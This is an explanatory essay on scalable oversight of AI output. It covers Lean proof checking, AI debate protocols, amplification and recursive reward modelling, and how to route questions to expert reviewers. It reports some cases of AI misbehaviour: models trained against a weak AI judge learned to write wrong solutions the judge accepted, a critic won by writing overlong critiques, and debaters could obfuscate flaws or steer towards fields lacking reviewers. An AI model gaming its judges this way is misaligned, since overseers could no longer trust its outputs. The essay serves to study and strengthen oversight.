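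The dosing recommendation has a similar problem, because it is correct only if the dose, the statistics and the join are all sound. One specialist's approval isn't enough to confirm it, but the recommendation should be stopped if any specialist finds a real fault.

### Letting a computer check the joins

In mathematics, a computer can check how the parts of a very long argument fit together, even if no person understands the whole. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*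 (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took about 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

Lean can check the joins between steps because every intermediate result is stated exactly, and later steps can use it only as stated. If a result holds only for positive numbers, Lean rejects any step that applies it to zero. In the dosing example, nobody had written down which patients the statistical result covered, so nothing stopped the AI from applying it to a 90-year-old.

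This also lets people contribute to a proof they don't fully understand. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians can divide a project among people who have never met. Slides from a talk about Lean (2026) describe how a team led by Johan Commelin verified a proof by Peter Scholze, who still had some doubts about it. The team verified the proof without fully understanding it and made only minor corrections.

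The checking programs can have bugs too. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, including in Lean's main checker. The community therefore used several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two come with a proof that their checking method can't accept a false theorem. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the main remaining risk is a fault in the software that runs such a checker. One of the two is a translation of the other into another language, because the same fault is very unlikely to affect both.

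### Checking that the theorem is the right one

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. Someone would eventually notice this mistake, because a false statement can't have a valid proof. A misstatement that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous, because Lean would accept its proof.

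Experts in both Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published it in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Vetting the statement took far less work than reading the proof, and mathematicians can reuse the vetted statement for any later proof of the theorem.

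Other statements take much more work to check. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. A formal proof can also cover less than a reader expects. Of 290 AI-generated mathematics papers that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed Lean's checks could easily have assumed it did.

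Mathematicians can know from a checked proof that a theorem is true before they have a full account of why, as happened with the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of several AI models and meant to present the proof in ordinary mathematical language. As of late November, the guide still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't prove outright.

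Most AI output makes claims about the world that a proof checker can't verify. A computer could check that the reduced dose prevents bleeding if doctors chose it without regard to each patient's risk, but it would take someone who knows how the hospital works to check whether the doctors in the records did so. A formal version of the argument would still help, because it would have to include this assumption explicitly, and the pharmacist could then see that somebody needed to check it.

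## Debate and the choice of judge

Most arguments are less precise than a formal proof, and many are too long for one person to check in full. Debate between two AI systems is meant to make such arguments easier to judge by narrowing the dispute to one claim that a person can check. If this works, the person may not need to know the field of the original question, and matching reviewers to questions would matter less.

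### How a debate narrows

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two systems see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave more true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win, but only one can. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best strategy.

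"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two systems debate where someone should go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first system then switches from Alaska to Hawaii, it loses, because it has conceded that Bali is better than Alaska. The debate ends when one system has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. A debate follows a single line of argument, whereas recursive oversight has people check many branches.

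Debate can make the judge's task much easier, as a mathematical example shows. Suppose a system claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below one million, when there are really 78,498. It must then state how many there are in each half of the range. If its two figures add up to 78,500, at least one is wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong figure. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after 20 halvings only one number is left. The judge then only has to check whether that number is prime, instead of counting all the primes below one million.

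Irving and colleagues proved that a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE through debate, if the debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. The researchers treat this result as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and real AI systems don't play perfectly.

### From a drug dose to a change log

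The dosing recommendation from the first section could go through a debate like this. One system defends the reduced dose because patients who received it bled less. The critic objects that doctors may have chosen it for patients already less likely to bleed. The defender replies that the hospital's software set the dose from a kidney test, and that the analysis compared only patients just above and just below the cut-off. The critic answers that the software began doing this in 2021, although the records start in 2019. The defender insists that the software began in 2018.

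| Claim in dispute | Who could judge it |
|---|---|
| The reduced dose is right for this patient | A clinical pharmacist |
| The reduced dose caused the drop in bleeding | A statistician |
| Software, not doctors, chose the dose | Someone who knows how the hospital prescribes |
| The software began doing so before the records start | Anyone who can read its change log |

The question began as one about pharmacology and ended as one about a date in a software log. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a dispute over a large change to a program comes down to which version of a library is in use. A judge can look that up without understanding the program.

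### When to choose the judge

The experiments below all fixed their judges in advance. Choosing judges this way is simple, but a router that saw only the original question would send the dosing debate to a pharmacist, who may know nothing about the software.

If the router waited until the dispute had narrowed, it could match the judge to the last claim. But where a debate should stop depends on who is judging, because a statistician can check some claims that a pharmacist can't. If the systems aren't told who will judge, they can't reliably stop at a claim that person can check. A system with a weak case might also steer the dispute towards a field where the organisation has no good reviewers. One compromise is to tell both systems which kinds of reviewer are available and pick the person at the end. If nobody in the pool can check the last claim, the systems should continue the debate.

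Choosing a new judge at each step would match expertise to the question most closely, but it takes more people, any of whom could make a mistake. If five judges each rule on one step and each is right 95% of the time, all five will be right only 77% of the time, assuming their mistakes are unrelated. Irving and colleagues also point out that a single statement can be harder to judge than a whole debate, just as an amateur can tell who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes.

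The person who reads the change log can confirm the date but may not know whether the date settles the argument. It may therefore be best to use two people. One is chosen at the end of the debate and checks the last claim. The other, a statistician, reads the whole debate and decides whether that claim determines the answer. No published study seems to have compared these options.

### Why matching might matter less

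The argument that debate reduces the need for matched reviewers has four premises:

1. When an answer is wrong, the opposing system can find the flaw.
2. The two systems can narrow the dispute to a claim that the judge is able to check.
3. The verdict on that claim settles the original question.
4. The judge decides on the evidence, not on presentation or prior belief.

All four conditions have to hold. Suppose the opponent finds the flaw in 90 of 100 wrong answers, the debate reaches a checkable and decisive claim in 80% of those cases, and the judge then rules correctly 90% of the time. The debate will catch about 65 of the 100 wrong answers. A better-matched judge could raise the 80% and the final 90%, but not the opponent's ability to find flaws.

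Irving and colleagues expected some people to be better judges than others. They suggested using majority votes, training judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and finding out which questions people can't judge confidently. They didn't suggest choosing a judge from the field in dispute.

### When neither side can find the flaw

An opponent may know that an answer is wrong without being able to show where the mistake is. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a system supports a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither it nor its opponent knows which. The opponent has to guess which one to challenge. In 99 cases out of 100, the judge, however expert, will examine a true subclaim, correctly find nothing wrong with it, and rule for the wrong side. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments emerged naturally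 in earlier experiments.

Prover–estimator debate removes the need for the opponent to find the flaw in an argument. One system, the prover, splits its argument into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither system can point to a mistake, the estimator wins.

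In a simplified version of the example, the estimator gives each of the 100 subclaims a probability of 99%. If the conclusion needs all of them and they are independent, it is 37% likely to be true (0.99¹⁰⁰). To win, the prover would have to show that one of the probabilities is clearly wrong, but it can't locate the flaw either.

An honest prover with 100 true subclaims would face the same difficulty. The protocol's guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore applies only to stable arguments, whose conclusions change little when the probabilities of their subclaims change slightly. Suppose a prover instead offers three independent pieces of evidence, each 80% likely to be sufficient by itself. The conclusion is then 99.2% likely to be true, and lowering each probability to 79% reduces this only to 99.1%. If a true answer has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. A corrected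 July 2026 version of the paper changes the definition of stability because the original definition led to an error in the main theorem.

Debate theory does not model a judge's field of expertise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgement as an oracle, a function O(u) that returns yes or no for any question u, so the same function answers questions about drug safety and about changes to a program. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses the same kind of oracle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) calculates how little of a debate a judge needs to inspect, but not what the judge must know to understand that part. A theory of how to route questions to reviewers would need a separate function Oⱼ(u), with its own errors, for each reviewer j, and would make the choice of j part of the protocol.

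### Checking a step in an unfamiliar field

Sometimes a judge can check a step without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. The debate narrows to a step in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Both systems agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a certain forgetful functor, that there is only one such forgetful functor, and that left adjoints are unique. They disagree about whether the free functor is therefore unique. Someone who has never heard of these objects can see that it must be. The losing system can't move on to another step, because it has already committed to where the first mistake is.

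The forum post *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* describes the hope behind this example, that judging an argument's logical structure may sometimes be enough when its content is too obscure. This is most plausible in mathematics, where terms have fixed meanings. In medicine, whether a patient counts as "similar" to those in a study is a matter of judgement, and someone outside the field may not notice when the two systems use the word differently.

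Some questions also depend on weighing several considerations, while a debate follows only one line of argument. For example, the reduced dose might cause slightly more strokes but many fewer bleeds. One system could summarise the balance and let the other challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues think this works when the considerations combine in a simple way, such as by addition, but are unsure whether it works in general.

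The judge also relies on every step that neither debater disputed. An opponent that could win by attacking one of those steps has a reason to do so, but it has to notice the error first. When both debaters are copies of the same model, they may miss the same errors, just as a router and the model under review can.

### Judges who couldn't see the text

Early experiments mostly gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In a test by Irving and colleagues, two programs saw a handwritten digit and revealed six of its pixels to an image classifier. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time when the programs chose the pixels in a debate and 59.4% when the pixels were random.

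Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate with people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), asking judges about a story that only the debaters could read. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for an answer that is right half the time. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael describes hiring half of New York University's debate team and finding that judges did significantly better with debate. Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), also with a story hidden from the judges, and found that human judges outperformed AI judges.

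These judges lacked information rather than training. A debater can supply the missing information by quoting the right sentence, which anyone can understand. But quoting a regression table doesn't help a pharmacist who has never learned to read one. We can therefore learn little from these results about reviewers from the wrong field.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing judges who lack ability. It added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic, and used weaker AI models instead of human judges. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer alone.

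### Judges who could see everything but knew less

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when debate helps weak judges. A strong model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The researchers scored the judge using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on right and wrong solutions. Compared with hearing only the solver's case, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

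Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. In the two of five pairs where debate failed, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. Neither condition held in those two pairs, so the results can't show how much each one matters.

The judge's own skill at the task was a poor guide to how much debate would help it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, yet its score as a judge rose by 14 points when it heard a debate. This is some of the best evidence that debate can make up for a lack of expertise. But anyone who understands the rules of these puzzles can check a specific objection, such as that a square breaks the pattern. A pharmacist who reads that an estimate suffers from "collider bias" may be unable to check the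 claim and have to take the critic's word for it.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

People from outside a field often have mistaken beliefs about it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about it. The AI advisers could cite relevant sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

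People with mainstream views gained most from having two advisers (debate) instead of one (consultancy). They were right 71.1% of the time after a debate and 55.9% after a consultancy. Sceptics were right 69.0% and 64.3% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When judges started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% kept the right answer. Ordinary review is closer to consultancy than to debate, because the reviewer usually sees only the AI's own case, and Recchia and colleagues found that people tend to look for support for that case.

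In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from non-experts about little-known developments in science and technology. In about half, the person started with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate and judged alone, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

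The rise is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. Each question had two options, so a debate that only left everyone unsure would have brought accuracy up to about 50%. The percentages imply that this group had 92 judges, so their true accuracy after the debate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%. A second group, whose members later discussed the debates, rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion. Guessing can't explain that rise, but it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The discussion did not improve accuracy further.

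Confidence was more useful here than in the medical studies described earlier. Across both groups, 61.3% of verdicts after a debate were right, rising to 74.0% when people reported at least 75% confidence. A pipeline could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to another judge. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The judges in both studies mainly lacked facts, which a debater can supply in a sentence. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions didn't require long chains of reasoning, and no domain experts had checked the statements. When AI models judged, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

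### Judges who respond to style

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric can win a debate. In the study, 369 people read debates about detective stories and named the culprit. In most debates, one side used a trick such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The estimate for jargon alone was 7.2 points, but the study was too small to establish the effect of any single trick.

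The order of speaking mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, so it may help to direct judges towards the evidence. The researchers kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, which may have made the effects larger than usual. Jargon might sway a pharmacist more in a debate about statistics than in one about drugs, but this study couldn't test that because detective stories need no specialist knowledge.

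The systems in these experiments argued as instructed, but training gives a system many chances to learn what a particular judge will accept. The Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one.

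A weaker judge was easier to exploit, but an extra round of debate made up for it. An organisation without a well-matched judge might therefore get some of the same benefit from a longer debate. In early runs without a word limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge by writing much longer critiques, and it won almost every debate even though many of the solutions were correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain complicated objections.

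### The comparison nobody seems to have made

According to *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), earlier research on debate had not explicitly compared different judges. Later studies have compared AI judges with each other, AI judges with human judges, and human judges who hold different beliefs. None seems to have given the same debates to experts in the relevant field and experts in another. Even *BLUEmed* (2026), a debate system for finding errors in clinical notes, uses an AI model rather than a physician as the judge. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) notes that debate still requires some expertise from human judges, but it is an open question how much they need and in which field.

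Researchers could find out by having pharmacists and statisticians judge AI recommendations with known flaws in both fields, half of them with a debate and half without. This would be a variant of sandwiching in which the judges are experts, but sometimes in the wrong subject. The results might look like these invented figures:

| | Right without a debate | Right with a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Matched experts | 90% | 92% |
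| Mismatched experts | 60% | 80% |

Here debate would cut the gap between matched and mismatched experts from 30 points to 12. By the formula in the first section, improving a router from 80% to 95% correct matches would then add 1.8 points to overall accuracy instead of 4.5. If mismatched experts improved no more than matched ones, routing would matter as much as before.

The researchers would need about 140 verdicts in each of the four groups, or roughly 550 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of this size. That is not many more than Carro and colleagues collected, though experts' time costs much more. The researchers could also record the field of each debate's last claim to measure how often a judge chosen based on the original question would have been the wrong person to ask.

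## Splitting a judgment among many reviewers

Recursive oversight covers more of an argument than a debate does, but someone has to decide how to split the question and who judges each part.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a method called iterated amplification, in which a human expert, H, trains a model, X, with X's own help:

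1. H receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H and X repeat this a fixed number of times.
3. H uses X's answers to answer the original question.
4. The developers train X to give H's final answer directly.

At first X answers at random, so H has to work alone. X then learns H's simplest answers, which H can use to answer slightly harder questions, and so on. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H asks subquestions and combines the answers, and this model produces X's training data.

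Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction and maintenance costs. H then weighs the answers, which takes value judgements as well as facts.

In their experiments, a fixed program rather than a person played the part of H on five computing tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, and the program had to split only 6,000 to 24,000 questions per task. But the researchers acknowledge that the results can't show whether people can split real questions well.

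### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to split the evaluation of an AI system's work instead of the work itself. In ordinary reward modelling, the reward model learns from a user's judgments of an AI agent's work. In the recursive version, the user first trains an agent on a task simple enough for the user to judge alone. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second agent on a harder task, and the process repeats.

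For example, to train an agent that writes research papers, the user would first train an assistant to review papers. The assistant would check whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the paper reports them accurately.

Leike and colleagues say the split has to cover every aspect of the work. If nobody evaluates one aspect, training may push it in any direction, including a harmful one. They suggest having one agent propose a split and another point out what it omits. They leave open whether small mistakes by early assistants grow into larger ones later.

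### Where someone has to choose a reviewer

Each proposal involves several choices about who judges what.

| Choice | Iterated amplification | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Who splits the question | H, and perhaps X later | The user, or one agent with another as critic |
| Who handles each part | Copies of X | The previous agent |
| Who checks the answers to the parts | Nobody separately, though H sees them | The user, when training the previous agent |
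| Who combines the answers | H | The user |
| Which person acts as H or the user | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who takes over if that person can't judge a part | Not specified | Not specified |

The last two rows matter most for matching expertise. Leike and colleagues write about a single user, who teaches at every level of the hierarchy. In iterated amplification, X should eventually behave like an enormous team of copies of H, so if H is a pharmacist, everyone on that team is a pharmacist.

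With enough copies and time, such a team might still work out the statistics from textbooks. Twenty minutes of online research wasn't enough for the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers, but the team in the proposal would have far more time.

Developers could instead use different people as H for different questions. They would then need a router to send each question to someone with the relevant expertise. If questions went to pharmacists and statisticians at random, the model would also learn to copy how pharmacists handle statistical questions.

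### A trial analysis in four parts

Suppose an AI system analyses a trial in which 2,000 patients took the reduced dose of blood thinner, and reports that 2.2% of them had serious bleeding. An AI assistant splits the review into four parts and sends each to a suitable specialist.

| Reviewer | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | Is the method sound if patients missed the final visit for unrelated reasons? | Yes |
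| Programmer | Does the code leave out patients who missed the final visit, as planned? | Yes |
| Pharmacist | Is a rate of 2.2% plausible for this dose? | Yes |
| Ethicist | Were patients free to leave the trial? | Yes |

All four verdicts are right, but the reported rate is wrong. Serious bleeding occurred in 100 patients, 60 of whom stopped taking the drug and missed the final visit. The code left out all 200 patients who missed that visit, so it counted 40 cases among 1,800 patients (2.2%) instead of 100 among 2,000 (5%).

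The statistician's question assumed that the missing patients were like the others. The pharmacist could have guessed that people who bleed stop taking a blood thinner, but didn't know that the code left those patients out. Better routing wouldn't have helped, because every part had already gone to a reviewer in the right field. The review needed a fifth question, about why patients missed the final visit, and a reviewer who could see both the code and the patients' notes.

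*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking research done by AI systems, includes a step that could expose this kind of gap. An auditor writes a sentence stating literally what each piece of code or proof checks, then compares it with the original claim. Here the sentence would be "the code calculates the bleeding rate among patients who attended the final visit", which doesn't match a claim about everyone in the trial.

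Splitting a question into more parts makes each part easier to judge but creates more pairs of parts that might affect each other. Four parts form 6 pairs, while 20 parts form 190. In most pairs, neither part will affect the other, but someone has to work out which pairs are the exceptions.

### How routing errors add up

If a review has 20 parts and each reaches a competent reviewer with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is

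0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

On average, one part per review goes to the wrong person, but nearly two-thirds of reviews have at least one misrouted part. To get every part to a competent reviewer in 95% of reviews, the router would have to be right about each part 99.7% of the time.

An organisation could have someone check the assignments, or give each part to two reviewers. The table assumes that one competent reviewer is enough for each part.

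| Arrangement | Parts with no competent reviewer | Reviews with every part covered |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer per part | 5% | 36% |
| A checker corrects half of the wrong assignments | 2.5% | 60% |
| A checker corrects 80% of them | 1% | 82% |
| Two reviewers per part, chosen independently | 0.25% | 95% |
| Two reviewers per part, but the second choice repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 2.5% | 60% |

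Assigning two reviewers to each part raises the number of reviews from 20 to 40, and most of the benefit disappears if the two choices tend to be wrong on the same parts. But overlap has another advantage. If the statistician in the trial example had also read the code, one person would have seen both the assumption and the rule that made it matter.

Routing errors may also come in groups. If the 20 parts are split evenly among four fields and the router sends each field's parts to one person, all 20 reach a competent reviewer 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The average number of misrouted parts is still one, but each mistake affects five parts.

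If an output has exactly one faulty part, that part has a 95% chance of reaching someone competent, so the 36% figure can make routing look worse than it is. The reviewers' own mistakes can matter more than routing errors. With perfect routing and reviewers who are each right 90% of the time, all 20 verdicts will be right in only 12% of reviews. If the router is right 95% of the time and mismatched reviewers are right 60% of the time, the share falls to 9%. An organisation that needs to be sure of every part would therefore need second reviewers even with perfect routing.

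### Early experiments with people

Ought (2018), a research organisation, tested factored cognition, the idea that people can solve problems in small pieces without knowing the big picture. In one set of experiments, each participant worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes and left notes for the next person. Participants solved four of the 40 puzzles in 281 attempts. In another set, people split reading-comprehension questions into subquestions. A question that takes one person 5–10 minutes took the group at least one or two hours.

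Ought had planned for a human manager to decide who worked on what, but this proved harder than expected, so a program assigned the work instead. It kept people from working on the same piece at once, spread the work evenly between questions and put subquestions first. None of these rules were based on what each participant was good at.

Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument one step at a time. One person read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, with supporting subclaims and quotations. A second person who had read the review added quotations against the claim. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

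Across 49 claims and 2,722 judgments, this method was right 69% of the time, compared with 55% when judges saw only the claim. It accepted 1 of the 25 false claims, but only 10 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the passing thresholds after seeing the results, and other settings gave accuracies as low as 55%.

With a more lenient threshold, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a film reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Every subclaim looked relevant, so judges didn't notice that none of them showed the reviewer was glad about the political statement.

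*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) applied the approach to whole novels. A fixed program cut each book into sections, a version of GPT-3 summarised them, and the model then summarised the summaries until one remained. Trained labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. Having them judge summaries against whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per judgment.

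The researchers tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which labellers read in full. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a score that some human summaries also received, but on average the model did much worse than people. Whole-book summaries scored lower than summaries of individual sections, because errors accumulated as section summaries were combined.

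One mistake came directly from the split. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A labeller who saw only that passage might have approved that reading, and a literary scholar with no more of the text would have had the same difficulty.

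### Reviewing the reviews

More recent work adds layers of review. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judging a review is easier than judging the original work. Its participants were 32 graduates, 22 of them from science and technology. Some answered exam questions, others compared two answers, and others compared two of those comparisons. At every level, participants gave their own final answer and could see all the earlier work.

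| Level | Maths, reviewing people's work | Harder maths, reviewing an AI model's work |
|---|---|---|
| Answering alone | 66.3% | 43.8% |
| Reviewing two answers | 82.5% | 68.8% |
| Reviewing two reviews | 90.6% | 70.3% |
| Reviewing two reviews of reviews | 93.8% | 65.6% |

Much of the improvement in the first column came from more effort. A majority vote among seven people answering alone, which takes about as much effort as the method in the last row, was right 85.9% of the time. Layered review was still more accurate.

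With AI output, the third layer of review didn't help. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 65.6%, a difference of three questions out of 64. That could be chance, but accuracy also fell at that level on the same questions with a smaller model. When AI models did all the reviewing, they showed clear weaknesses at the higher levels. Wen and colleagues assigned people to levels at random, so the study can't show what matching them by subject would have added.

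*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to routing by field. Its system checks medical cases for safety. A recruiter model lists the specialties a case needs, and a router model assigns each specialist to one of three tiers. The specialists are language models with prompts such as "cardiologist" or "medical ethicist". Lower tiers can pass difficult cases up, and a final model combines the opinions.

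On a benchmark of ethical dilemmas in triage, the system was right 62.0% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the best alternative and 55.1% for one model playing all the roles in turn. Every specialist in this test was the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A prompt can focus the model on the heart, but it doesn't give the "cardiologist" knowledge the "ethicist" lacks, and both may miss the same things.

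The system also chooses its whole team at the start. If the recruiter leaves out a statistician that a case needs, no later tier can add one. The researchers tested removing tiers and reordering the models, but not replacing a relevant specialty with an irrelevant one.

In a small additional study, six human doctors judged the same 20 triage cases, and their feedback raised the system's accuracy from 40% to 60%, a gain of four cases. The doctors agreed moderately about whether a case had needed human oversight (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but very little about whether the system's final recommendation was appropriate (0.26).

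That disagreement illustrates an objection in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Most proposals assume that one person can judge each part correctly, but some parts may still require judgement calls on which experts disagree. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true of difficult research.

None of these experiments matched human specialists to parts of a question by field. Even the term "domain expert" can mislead. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), which tests a system that writes literature surveys, uses it for three AI researchers who rated every topic, including nine outside computer science. The paper discloses this and adds that they weren't asked to verify every technical claim. One practical reason is a shortage of suitable experts. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) recommends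 dividing questions into fields in whatever way leads to the right experts, but notes that few senior specialists both understand language models and want to evaluate them.

### Who reviews the router?

If an AI assistant splits the question and picks the reviewers, someone has to check those choices. If another AI system checks them, its work also needs checking, and so on. Ought ran into this problem in 2018, when it considered letting its question-answering system decide which piece of work to show each participant. That decision would become another question for the system to answer.

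The regress would matter less if the choice of reviewer were much easier to check than the original answer, and it probably often is. A hospital manager who knows no statistics can see that a trial analysis needs a statistician. An organisation can also agree once on a list of required fields of expertise and use it for thousands of trials. A reviewer who receives the wrong part can send it back, which corrects some mistakes that the checker misses.

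A program can do some of the checking. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts the relevant facts and a program checks them by strict logic. A program could similarly confirm that every part labelled "statistics" went to a statistician. But a model would still assign the labels, and the program would not catch a wrong one.

The case against splitting a judgment is strongest when the split leaves out something important. In the trial example, a manager would have approved all four assignments. Noticing the missing question required some understanding of both the statistics and the drug, which is close to the expertise needed to review the analysis itself. Ought's judges also did badly at spotting missing evidence, even in arguments about film reviews.

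Leike and colleagues also point out that judging an answer may be no easier than producing it when there are only a few possible answers, as with a yes-or-no question. Picking one of four reviewers is such a choice. They add that an explanation makes an answer easier to check, so a router should have to give reasons for its choices, such as "the conclusion depends on which patients the code left out".

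More layers of checking help only if they catch different mistakes. In the 20-part example, adding a second checker that corrects 80% of the remaining mistakes would raise the share of fully covered reviews from 82% to 96%. If 1% of parts go wrong in a way that no layer can detect, that share cannot exceed 82%, however many layers there are.

Long chains of AI agents raise the same issue. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers an agent that delegates to a second, which delegates part of the task to a third. The first must trust the second's ability to verify the third's work, and the paper suggests having a trusted outside body certify the second agent's monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the coordinating system responsible for coherent oversight of the whole chain. These measures clarify who is accountable,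 but the certifier or operator still needs enough expertise to recognise a bad assignment.

People can end the regress by making some of the decisions themselves. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, a person sets the claims and the conditions for accepting them before the AI system starts work. For a routing decision, that person could list the questions a review must answer and only then look at the assistant's split. The order matters because *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* found that people who revised a model's draft evaluation criteria tended to make only small changes. Doing this for every output would take too long, but an organisation could do it for new kinds of question and for outputs in its audit samples.
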